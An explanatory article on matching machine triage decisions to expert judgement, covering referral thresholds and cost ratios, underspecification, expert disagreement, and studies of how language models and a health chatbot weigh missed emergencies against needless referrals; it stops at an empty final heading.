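# Matching machine decisions to expert judgement when cases are uncertain or new

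## What it means to match expert judgement, and why unfamiliar cases are harder

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. The simplest triage system uses a few facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms, temperature and heart rate, to decide whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. Nurses and doctors have long done this work, and people now use machines for it too. People usually expect such a machine to match expert judgement, which means deciding as a good nurse or doctor would.

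Expert judgement here means the decision that a person with relevant training and experience makes on a case, whether or not it proves correct. A nurse who sends home a patient with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart attack has probably judged well, even if that patient goes on to have one. A machine can therefore match the experts when they are wrong, or be right when it disagrees with them. Developers still measure machines against expert judgement, partly because outcomes are often late or unclear, and partly because some decisions have no agreed right answer. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which announced a programme on this problem by the US military's research agency, gives combat, medical triage and disaster relief as settings for such decisions.

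It is easy to count how often a machine agreed with experts on past cases, but harder to know whether it will agree with them on the next patient. A familiar case resembles those the builders used to train the machine and check its agreement with experts. An unfamiliar case differs from those in a way that could change the right decision. A patient who takes a drug that slows the heart may well be unfamiliar in this sense. A patient whose surname appears nowhere in the records is new but still familiar, because the surname has no bearing on the decision.

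### How a machine comes to make the decision

A programmer could write the triage rules by hand, but in machine learning the computer derives them from examples, called training data. Here, the training data are records of past patients, each paired with the answer the machine should learn to give, such as the doctor's decision. Training adjusts the machine's internal numbers until its answers come close to the recorded ones. The result is a model, a function that takes the facts of a case and returns an answer.

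Many medical models return a risk rather than a decision. As Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) describe in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, these models usually take several facts about the patient and return a number between 0 and 1. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it puts the risk of cancer at 30%, we would expect 30 out of 100 women with that prediction to have cancer.

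To check a model, its builders usually hold back a random sample of the records from training, then compare the model's answers on that sample with the recorded ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a check of the model's aggregate performance on future cases drawn from the same source as the training data. A good result doesn't guarantee that the model will be right about any single patient, or that it will perform well on patients from somewhere else.

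A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers in words and can take on almost any kind of case. Someone can describe their symptoms to it and ask whether to go to hospital. The decision depends on how likely they are to need treatment and on how bad a needless visit would be compared with a missed illness, but the reply may be a plain recommendation that mentions neither.

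### The referral threshold

A decision depends on its decision parameters, which are the probabilities of the outcomes, the costs and values attached to them, and the options available. In the triage example, the options are to refer the patient or not, *p* is the probability that the patient needs emergency care, and the costs are those of a missed emergency and a needless referral. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) similarly divide a triage decision into an estimate of what is likely to be true and a judgement of how much the consequences matter. They point out that two clinicians can agree on the estimate and still recommend different things because they disagree about how much the consequences matter.

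Only the relative size of the two costs affects the choice, so let a needless referral cost 1 and a missed emergency cost *r*. The number *r* is the cost ratio: how many times worse one error is than the other. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system refers the patient, it makes a mistake only when there is no emergency, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of referring is 1 − *p*. If it does not refer, it makes a mistake only when there is an emergency, and the expected cost is *p* × *r*. Referring is the cheaper choice when

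*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 1/(1 + *r*).

| Cost ratio *r* | Refer when *p* exceeds | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | an emergency is more likely than not |
| 5 | 0.17 | about one chance in six |
| 10 | 0.09 | about one chance in eleven |

A patient has a 12% chance of needing emergency care. If an unnecessary referral counts as a loss of 1, referring the patient has an expected loss of 0.88. If a missed emergency is 5 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, not referring has an expected loss of 0.60, so the patient stays at home. If it is 10 times as bad, the expected loss of not referring rises to 1.20, and the same patient goes to hospital.

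The formula can also be used in reverse. Anyone who uses a threshold *t* acts as if missing a case were (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not they ever thought about it. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* gives the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A suggested risk threshold of 0.075 for starting treatment implies that misclassifying a person who will develop the disease is about 12 times worse than misclassifying one who will not. Builders commonly pick the threshold that classifies the most patients correctly. As Wynants and colleagues note, this treats both errors as equally bad, and hardly anyone believes that about emergency triage.

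Correct decisions are rarely free, and the full formula allows for this. Write M for the cost of a missed case, N for a needless intervention, T for a case found and treated, and H for a healthy person left alone. For a calibrated model the threshold is then

*t* = (N − H) / (N + M − T − H).

Wynants and colleagues work this through for a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer before surgery. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 5 for a needless operation, 15 for a cancer found and treated (early detection does not save everyone) and 0 for a correct all-clear. The threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. The correct ratio for the short formula is 80 to 5, or 16, because finding the cancer lowers the score by 80, from 95 to 15. Using 95 to 5 would give a ratio of 19 and a threshold of 5%, which is a small error here. The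 error would be large for a disease that doctors can do little about. If treatment lowered the score only from 95 to 75, the correct ratio would be 4 and the threshold 20%.

The best decision also depends on which options are available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor with three options, rather than the two in a referral decision: withhold treatment, order a test first, or treat at once. This creates two thresholds, one for testing and one for treating without a test, and both depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

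### Uncertain parameters and novel ones

All of this assumes that someone can supply the numbers. A parameter is uncertain when people know that it matters but do not know its value. Early in an outbreak, doctors know that the chance of sudden deterioration should affect whom they refer, but they have only a rough idea of it. A parameter is novel when nobody allowed for it. Suppose a chemical leak fills a waiting room with patients whose symptoms look like mild asthma, and the system has no input for chemical exposure. Better estimates of the existing inputs would not make up for the missing one.

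An older distinction from economics helps with the first kind. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations where we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations where we don't, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with similar cases. Chest pain in a 60-year-old is close to risk because hospitals have seen it many thousands of times, while the first patients with an unknown illness present uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers have adopted the distinction under other names. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) matches Knight's uncertainty with "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

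Knight also argued that the distinction makes no difference to conduct in a single decision, because the person still turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on it. The threshold formula supports this, since a 12% drawn from ten thousand records and a 12% that someone guessed lead to the same referral. But a triage machine makes many decisions. If the 12% is a guess and the true figure is 4%, the machine will repeat the same mistake on every patient of that type, and the errors will not average out. The two figures also stop being equivalent when there is another option, such as gathering more information or deferral, which means passing the decision to a person.

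Novel parameters are harder to handle because you can't put a probability on something you haven't thought of. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness: the decision-maker does not know what the relevant possibilities are, or sometimes what the options are. Their example is a conservationist who must decide whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers two possibilities, that the moth eats the cactus and that it does not, and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. These add up to one but leave out a third possibility, that the moth becomes a pest itself and eats native plants, and refining the 0.9 would not reveal it. In Australia in the 1920s the moth did clear the cactus, but some other introductions of this sort ended badly. A triage model that must divide its probability among a fixed list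 of conditions has the same defect, because its percentages will add up to 100 even for a patient whose condition is not on the list.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn which sorts of situation tend to bring surprises, even though they cannot predict what they will become aware of.

### Two rules that agree on every past patient

A long record of agreement with experts doesn't settle whether a model matches their judgement. In an invented example, a hospital has records of patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every patient the doctors referred had a temperature above 38 °C and a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, and none of the other patients had either. One model refers anyone with a fever, and another refers anyone with a fast heart rate. Both models agree with the doctors on every patient in the records.

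Now a man arrives with a temperature of 39.2 °C and a heart rate of 84. He takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and can hide this warning sign. The fever rule refers him, but the heart-rate rule does not. The records can't show which rule matches the doctors' judgement because they contain no patient with one sign and not the other, and adding ten thousand more patients like the earlier ones would not change that.

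The fever rule looks better to someone with some medical knowledge. NICE's *Face-to-face assessment*, part of official British guidance on suspected sepsis, tells clinicians to read the heart rate in context because medicines such as beta-blockers may affect it. But NICE also tells clinicians not to rely on fever alone to rule sepsis in or out, since some people with sepsis never develop a fever, including some who are older, very frail or having treatment for cancer. The fever rule would miss a frail woman of 85 with a normal temperature and a heart rate of 120. The doctors may well have been following neither rule, and instead asking whether the patient had a serious infection, using whichever signs they could trust in that patient.

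There are more than two candidates, too:

| Patient | Fever rule | Heart-rate rule | Refer on either sign | Refer only on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs (in the records) | refer | refer | refer | refer |
| Neither sign (in the records) | no | no | no | no |
| Fever only (man on a beta-blocker) | refer | no | refer | no |
| Fast heart only (frail woman) | no | refer | refer | no |

Two yes-or-no findings make four combinations. The records cover two of them, and a rule could decide either way on each of the other two, so 2 × 2 = 4 different rules agree with the experts on every recorded patient. Ten yes-or-no findings make 1,024 combinations. If the records covered 1,000 of those, 24 would still be open, and 2 to the power of 24, or nearly 17 million, different rules would agree with the experts on every recorded patient.

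D'Amour and colleagues call the general problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-back records. Which model it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training. One of these models may capture what the experts were really doing, but a process that selects models only by their performance on the records cannot distinguish it from the others.

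They separate this from a second problem, in which the records favour the wrong rule. Their example is a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink markings around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted their opinion very well. But it would be no use once the model was helping to make the diagnosis, before anyone had marked the lesion. Closer agreement with past judgements makes the model worse in this case, whereas it makes no difference in the fever case.

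Philosophy has a purer version of this puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes Saul Kripke's example of a person who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and who works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition for numbers lower than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both addition and quaddition. The builder of a triage system is in a better position than this person, because the doctors can still say what they would do with the man on the beta-blocker if someone thinks to ask them.

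If nobody asks, the machine's decision depends on which earlier patients it treats as similar to him. He resembles those the doctors referred if it groups patients by temperature, and those they sent home if it groups them by pulse. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves the general point for agents that average over past situations.

### Ways in which agreement fails

The beta-blocker is an example of a new input, meaning a fact or combination of facts that was not in the training data. Agreement can also fail when every input looks ordinary but the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed. Suppose that 80% of emergency patients have a fever, and 20% of other patients do. If 5% of all patients are emergencies, a patient with a fever has about a 17% chance of being one. If only 1% are emergencies, that chance is about 4%. With a cost ratio of 10, the threshold for sending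 a patient to hospital is 9%, so only the first patient should go, although the two patients' charts may be identical. Both failures are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a machine was trained on and the cases it is now used on, and both make its probability estimates unreliable.

The costs can change even when the probabilities don't. A model that learns to copy doctors' past decisions also copies their cost ratio, which the records seldom state. If another hospital buys the system, that ratio may not suit it, and a high agreement score from the first hospital won't show the mismatch. Yamin and colleagues observe that a crowded urban emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may all reasonably want different trade-offs. Wynants and colleagues note that long waiting lists lower the ratio, because each needless referral delays someone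 who does need care. They add that reliable cost figures are rare and may not carry over to other places or times.

New options cause a different problem. If the health service opened a same-day clinic, doctors who used to refer borderline patients to the emergency department because the alternative was a wait until Monday would send many of them to the clinic instead. No past record contains that choice. A model trained on those records will keep reproducing what doctors did when they had two options, and its agreement with the records will still look excellent.

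Finally, the experts may be unsure themselves, which leaves the machine with no definite judgement to match. This is common even in test cases written by doctors. Of the 960 case descriptions that Yamin and colleagues reused from an earlier test of a health chatbot, 384 (40%) were "edge" cases, in which physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were uncertain whether that meant going to the emergency department immediately. For such a case, the outputs "refer" and "see a doctor tomorrow" may both be within the range of competent opinion, and passing the case to a person may not produce a firmer answer.

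## Choosing which expert judgements to match

When experts disagree, the builder of a triage machine has to decide which of their judgements it should match. Suppose ten doctors read the notes of a 70-year-old woman with sudden dizziness. Seven would send her to the emergency department and three would not, and one of those three is the hospital's stroke specialist. She goes to hospital, where a scan finds nothing. The builder now has four possible answers to record for her:

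| Target | Answer the machine trains on |
|---|---|
| Later outcome | no emergency |
| One named expert (the stroke specialist) | do not refer |
| Majority of the panel | refer |
| The panel's whole spread of answers | 70% refer, 30% do not |

### What each target gives up

A recorded outcome is usually a proxy objective, a goal written down for a machine that stands in for what its designers want, even though outcomes look like the most objective choice. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that a triage model that predicts hospital admission may miss patients whose needs never lead to admission, including those who did well because someone treated them promptly. Many outcomes are also missing, since a hospital gets a test result only if a doctor orders the test. This problem is worst for a new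 kind of case, because few outcomes exist at first and none will accumulate if every doctor sends such patients home untested.

One expert gives a more coherent target than several, and DARPA's In the Moment programme sets out to match machines to particular decision-makers. A model of one expert can even be more accurate than that expert. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg, who ran the experiment, fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On further patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it removed the clinician's inconsistency. But those patients had all taken the same test, so they were familiar cases. The formula used only 11 test scales, so it could not respond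 to anything odd about a patient that the clinician might have noticed. It would also repeat any error the clinician made consistently.

A majority vote reduces the influence of one person's quirks, but it records a 13 to 12 split the same way as a 25 to 0 vote. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, argue that discarding the minority as noise is often a mistake, because people may disagree when they have different information or values, or when the case is ambiguous. This matters most when a case is new. If nine doctors diagnose the chemical-leak patients with asthma and the tenth, a toxicologist, suspects a gas, a majority vote records only the asthma diagnosis.

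Recording the whole spread keeps the toxicologist's answer. Medical educators do something similar in script concordance tests, which give partial credit for answers that only some of a panel chose. But recording the spread requires several opinions on every case, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that an organisation's records often hold only one. For a new case the machine would have to predict the spread, which can be very hard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to predict disagreement among the physicians who grade chatbots' answers to health questions in the HealthBench dataset. Given one case that split the physicians and one that did not, their best model built from surface features, such as the length of the answer, picked out the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They cite a better result, 78%,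 for predicting expert disagreement about diabetic eye disease, where the task is more standardised.

### Learning from experts where they are consistent

De-Arteaga and colleagues combine two of these targets, using the experts' decisions for cases on which experts are consistent and outcomes for the rest. The consistent cases are hard to find when only one expert has seen each patient.

The method first trains a model to predict what an expert would decide. If the model is well calibrated and gives "refer" a probability above 95% for some group of patients, experts did refer nearly all of them. But that could still reflect one person's habit. Suppose a single night nurse saw almost every patient with a certain complaint and always sent them home. The model would predict "send home" with high confidence, although no other nurse had given an opinion. So the method also estimates how much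 each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more. It accepts a case as consistent if many experts influence the prediction and push it the same way, or if no expert has a noticeable influence. These cases take the expert's decision as their training label, and all other cases keep the recorded outcome. A final model then trains on the mixed labels.

They tested this with real vital signs from emergency-department patients and 20 simulated triage experts. In the simulation, patients needed priority if they would later be admitted to hospital, were over 65 or were in severe pain. Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

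| How the simulated experts erred | Outcomes only | Expert decisions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out 72% of younger, pain-free patients who would be admitted | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half the experts screened out every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All screened out 80% of the women who needed priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All screened out every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

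In the first row, the model trained only on the experts' decisions did worse than guessing, yet the combined model beat the one trained on outcomes. The method had used what the experts knew about older patients and those in pain, and mostly left out their errors about other patients. The method fails in the last row, where every expert shares the same absolute prejudice. Their decisions are then perfectly consistent, so the method treats the prejudice as knowledge, and data on decisions alone cannot be used to tell the two apart. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the expert labels change the share of each group that the model selects. In the last row, the gap between women and men changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the other bias simulations. A large change is only a warning, because the experts may instead have been correcting a bias in the outcomes.

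They also applied the method to 46,544 calls to child-abuse hotlines in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's existing tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home, while the call workers were trying to judge the broader question of whether the child was at risk. The combined model was better than a model trained on removals alone at finding cases in which a social worker later confirmed the report or the family received services. It was about as good at predicting removals. These comparisons cover only the calls that workers chose to investigate, because the others have no outcomes.

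The method helps less with unfamiliar cases, because its estimate of consistency holds only for cases from the same source as the records. In the sepsis example, a model of the doctors' decisions could confidently predict either answer for the man on the beta-blocker, depending on which sign it relied on, so its prediction would not be evidence of what doctors think about him.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

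Consistent experts can still be wrong, so a builder needs some way of telling when their judgement is likely to be good. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition works well. They expected to disagree but largely agreed. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a pattern from memory. It can develop only when the environment contains regular cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the person has been able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

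Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition. Experts in one long study predicted events no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because those events depend on too much that nobody can foresee.

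Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His judgements matched the outcomes very well, so a machine trained on his judgements or on the outcomes would have learned the same mistake.

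If intuition depends on practice, an expert's authority should be weakest on cases that nobody has practised on. Kahneman and Klein accept this. Physicians sometimes meet diagnostic problems that are new to them, and firefighters with years of experience may have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when its heat shielding is damaged. Experts may not notice when they lack the relevant skill, because confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. Someone skilled at one task can feel just as sure about a related task at which they have no skill.

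This is a serious problem for relying on experts whenever the machine lacks data, but it affects fewer cases than it might seem, because a case missing from the machine's records may be routine for a doctor. The records contain no one like the man on the beta-blocker, but an emergency doctor has probably treated many patients on the same drug. The problem does apply to the chemical leak, which is new to most doctors as well as absent from the records.

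Even then, experts can reason from causes as well as recognise patterns. A doctor who sees twelve people from one building develop what looks like asthma in the same hour can work out that asthma doesn't spread like that, and look for something they all breathed in. The fire commanders Klein studied did something similar when they imagined how a plan would unfold and changed it if it seemed likely to fail. Experts can also notice that a situation is odd, which Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, can tell that a case fits no familiar category and that they need to search deliberately for the diagnosis.

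The reply is persuasive that experts can notice when something is wrong, but less persuasive that they will know what to do next. A doctor can be right that these patients do not have asthma and still choose the wrong treatment. For new cases, a builder should give experts time and record what they think is causing the symptoms, whether anything looks odd and what they would check, because a quick "refer" or "do not refer" reflects the part of their judgement that practice has not trained.

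### Measuring how far experts agree

Raw agreement can be misleading because people sometimes agree by luck. If two doctors each refer half their patients at random, they will both refer 25% of them and both send home another 25%, so they will agree on 50%. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two experts agree on 70% of cases and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, their kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.4, which means they achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

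The correction matters more when one answer is rare. If each doctor refers only 10% of patients, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Doctors who agree on 90% of these cases have a kappa of 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is hardly better than that of the pair who agreed on 70%. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two people.

A single agreement figure can also hide where experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on one borderline type. In HealthBench itself, physicians, who were grading a chatbot's answers rather than treating patients, split on 22.5% of cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referral. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and most of the variation was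 specific to the case. A builder therefore can't remove the disagreement by leaving out a few unusually strict or lenient doctors, and should measure agreement separately on the unusual cases.

### How language models answer when people are split

A language model has usually not trained on any particular panel's decisions, but its answers might still reflect disagreement among experts. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* with ValuePrism, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values, for example holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Twenty-five US physicians each chose one recommendation in every case, and 12 language models each answered every case ten times.

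The physicians agreed little (kappa 0.244), and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the dilemmas. The models also did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. The average correlation between model variation and physician disagreement was −0.005, where a value near 1 would mean that they rose and fell together. The instruction to choose an option did not cause this, since about 99% of answers still recommended one after the researchers removed that instruction. The written explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before favouring one side, so a reader could easily think the answer was balanced and not learn that half the panel would have advised the opposite.

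The study asked each physician only once, and a physician asked the same question ten times might be just as consistent as the models, so their consistency is not a fault in itself. Eight of the 12 models also had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four gave much less weight to the patient's own wishes, between 6% and 13% of the total, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The concern is that a hospital that installs one model gives all its patients advice based on the same strong priorities, whereas a patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can ask another doctor. The 44% figure may not describe physicians in general, because the panel was a small volunteer sample, mostly from academic hospitals.

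Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found a similar pattern with somewhat older models. They used earlier studies in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, given facts such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. These are ordinary moral judgements rather than expert ones. Across 14 choices, people picked the minority option 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. The models agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often disagreed when the considerations conflicted. For example, people generally favoured the younger patient but might choose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer, whereas two of the models still chose the younger patient.

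The researchers also offered the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly often, but the models rarely did, even when the option was reworded as "I need more information". Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) partly corrected this. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 of the 40 choices made by each of 132 people and tested them on the other ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% without the coin option, and from 45% to 66% with it. A simple decision tree did about as well.

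The fine-tuned models also began to flip the coin, but more than 60% of their flips fell on cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of those misses may be unavoidable, because people's indecision was spread fairly evenly over the cases and may be hard for anyone to predict. A builder who checked only how often a model flipped the coin would have seen an improvement without noticing that most of its flips were for the wrong patients.

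### Reproducing, reporting or settling disagreement

A machine could reproduce the panel's disagreement by varying its answers in the same proportions, so that it refers the woman with dizziness 70% of the time. This matches the panel as a group but randomly treats identical patients differently. It also agrees less often with individual doctors. A machine that always refers her agrees with a randomly chosen panel member 70% of the time, while one that copies the spread agrees 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Reproducing the spread makes sense for simulating how a group of doctors would behave, but it is a poor way to decide a patient's treatment.

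It is better for the machine to report the disagreement, by giving one recommendation and adding, for example, that about three in ten doctors would advise against it. Ni and colleagues found that language models estimate such a split better when asked for it directly than when asked for a single answer ten times and the answers are counted. On examples that had divided people, the direct question gave the closer estimate in 98% of comparisons. Models trained to reason on problems with one correct answer usually did worse on those examples than similar models without that training. The tasks were labelling hate speech, emotions and helpful chatbot replies, so the results may not carry over to medicine. On a new case, the reported split is also a prediction, because no panel has judged the case. Readers also need to keep the split separate from the patient's risk, because "70% of doctors would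 refer her" does not mean that she has a 70% chance of an emergency.

Someone still has to decide what happens to the patient, since giving no answer may leave her at home. How to decide depends on why the experts disagree. Sometimes they lack a fact that the machine could ask for. In HealthBench, missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while true medical ambiguity made almost no difference. If physicians disagreed on 20% of clear cases, that increase would mean they disagreed on about 39% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording. Asking is therefore a sensible first step, but it won't remove most disagreements, because this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

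In other cases the experts have the same facts and agree on the risk, but weigh the two errors differently. If all ten doctors put the woman's chance of an emergency at 12%, the seven who would refer her may consider a missed emergency ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and the other three only five times as bad. Asking more doctors or testing the machine's accuracy further would not settle which ratio to use for her, so someone has to decide.

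## Stating the costs and priorities behind a decision

A machine's decisions imply a cost ratio even if nobody chose one. Suppose a triage machine and an experienced nurse give every patient the same probability of an emergency. The nurse refers anyone above 10%, which implies a cost ratio of 9, while the machine refers anyone above 30%, which implies a ratio of about 2.3. They will disagree about every patient between the two thresholds. Better medical data would not resolve this, because the machine's probabilities already match the nurse's.

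### A chatbot that missed half the emergencies

To an observer, this kind of error looks much like medical ignorance. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot feature that answers health questions and suggests how soon to see a clinician. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each description had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned misleading reassurance or alarm, and whether something such as poor insurance made care hard to reach. Three physicians set the correct answers on a four-level scale, from monitoring symptoms at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

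The tool recommended the emergency department in 31 of its 64 answers about clear emergencies (48%) and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other 33. All 64 answers came from four descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool missed none of 128 emergencies, so the 48% figure describes two difficult conditions better than emergencies in general.

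The tool's explanations of the asthma cases often mentioned the warning sign. One answer noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In borderline cases, where the physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 48 hours, the tool similarly chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. It may have underestimated the danger, or it may have required a lot of danger before sending anyone to hospital, but its decisions alone can't show which.

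### Recovering a cost ratio from decisions

Yamin and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by asking language models two questions about each case, in separate conversations. One asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now, without mentioning costs or decisions. The other asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. Comparing the answers reveals the cost ratio. If a model gives five patients probabilities of 4%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 70%, and answers yes only for the last two, its threshold is between 25% and 40%, so its cost ratio is between 1.5 and 3.

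Real decisions are less tidy, and a model may refer one patient at 20% and send another home at 30%. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic curve, in which the chance of referral rises gradually with the probability *p*. With N as the cost of a needless referral and M as the cost of a missed emergency, the curve is

chance of referral = 1 / (1 + e^(N(1 − *p*) − M*p*)).

The exponent is the expected cost of referring minus the expected cost of not referring. The two are equal at the familiar threshold, where the chance of referral is 50%. If N is 2 and M is 10, for example, the model refers a patient with a 30% risk about 83% of the time and a patient with a 5% risk about 20% of the time. Fitting the curve means finding the N and M that make the model's actual decisions most probable. Doubling both N and M does not move the threshold, but it makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper.

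The version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested was no longer available, so the reanalysis used GPT-5-mini, the model reported to run it, and several others. The main analysis left out the 384 borderline cases and kept 576, of which 64 were emergencies. In those 576 cases, ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital needlessly. The other model families in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies by default, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

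Yet all the models, including GPT-5-mini, ranked cases very well, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Leaving out borderline cases made this easier, but the figure was still 88% to 94% on a larger set of 1,248 cases that counted them as emergencies. Yamin and colleagues conclude that differences in performance came mostly from the models' implied priorities.

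Whether the tool did worse than the others also depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. The tool missed 33 emergencies and made about 51 needless referrals. A model at the weaker end of both ranges, with 94% caught and 28% false alarms, would miss about 4 and make about 143 needless referrals. If the two errors were equally bad, the tool would do better, with a total of 84 against 147. If a missed emergency were five times as bad, the tool would do worse, with a weighted total of 216 against 163. The totals are equal when a missed emergency is about 3.2 times as bad as a needless referral, and few doctors would rate missing a severe asthma attack that low.

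### What changed when the researchers stated a ratio

The researchers then repeated the yes-or-no question and stated how bad each error was, for example 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit. When a missed emergency was rated 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, and needless referrals did not increase. On the larger set of cases, the share rose by roughly 30%, and needless referrals increased slightly.

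A change of priorities alone should not achieve this much. Lowering a threshold normally refers more patients both with and without emergencies, so a gain without extra false alarms suggests that the default decisions made poor use of the model's probabilities. Yamin and colleagues similarly caution that no single cost ratio fully explains the tool's failures, because using GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. They also note that OpenAI has not disclosed the product's instructions and safeguards, so nobody outside the company can reproduce it exactly.

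Across 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the default recovered ratios ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of safety. A tool with such a ratio could still miss half the emergencies, because the ratio compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities, and most of the models had poorly calibrated probabilities. For example, a model that refers anyone above 25% has an implied cost ratio of 3, but it will miss real emergencies if it gives them a probability of only 20%. A builder who saw only the missed emergencies might blame the model's priorities instead of its low probability estimates.

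Models also differed in how closely they followed a stated ratio, across seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on (working through a problem before answering) followed the ratio closely over most of the range. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded as the ratio changed. Claude models moved in the right direction but not as far as instructed, especially at the extremes.

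A hospital can avoid this problem by having the model output only a probability and applying the threshold itself. Clinicians choose a cost ratio and review a sample of local cases, and the hospital uses whichever threshold gives the lowest total cost on that sample. This works even with poorly calibrated probabilities, as long as the model ranks patients well. If the model gives most emergencies 20% and most other patients 5%, a threshold of 10% will separate most of them. The threshold is reliable only while new patients resemble the reviewed ones, so the hospital would need to check it again when its patient population changes.

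### Other explanations for the same failures

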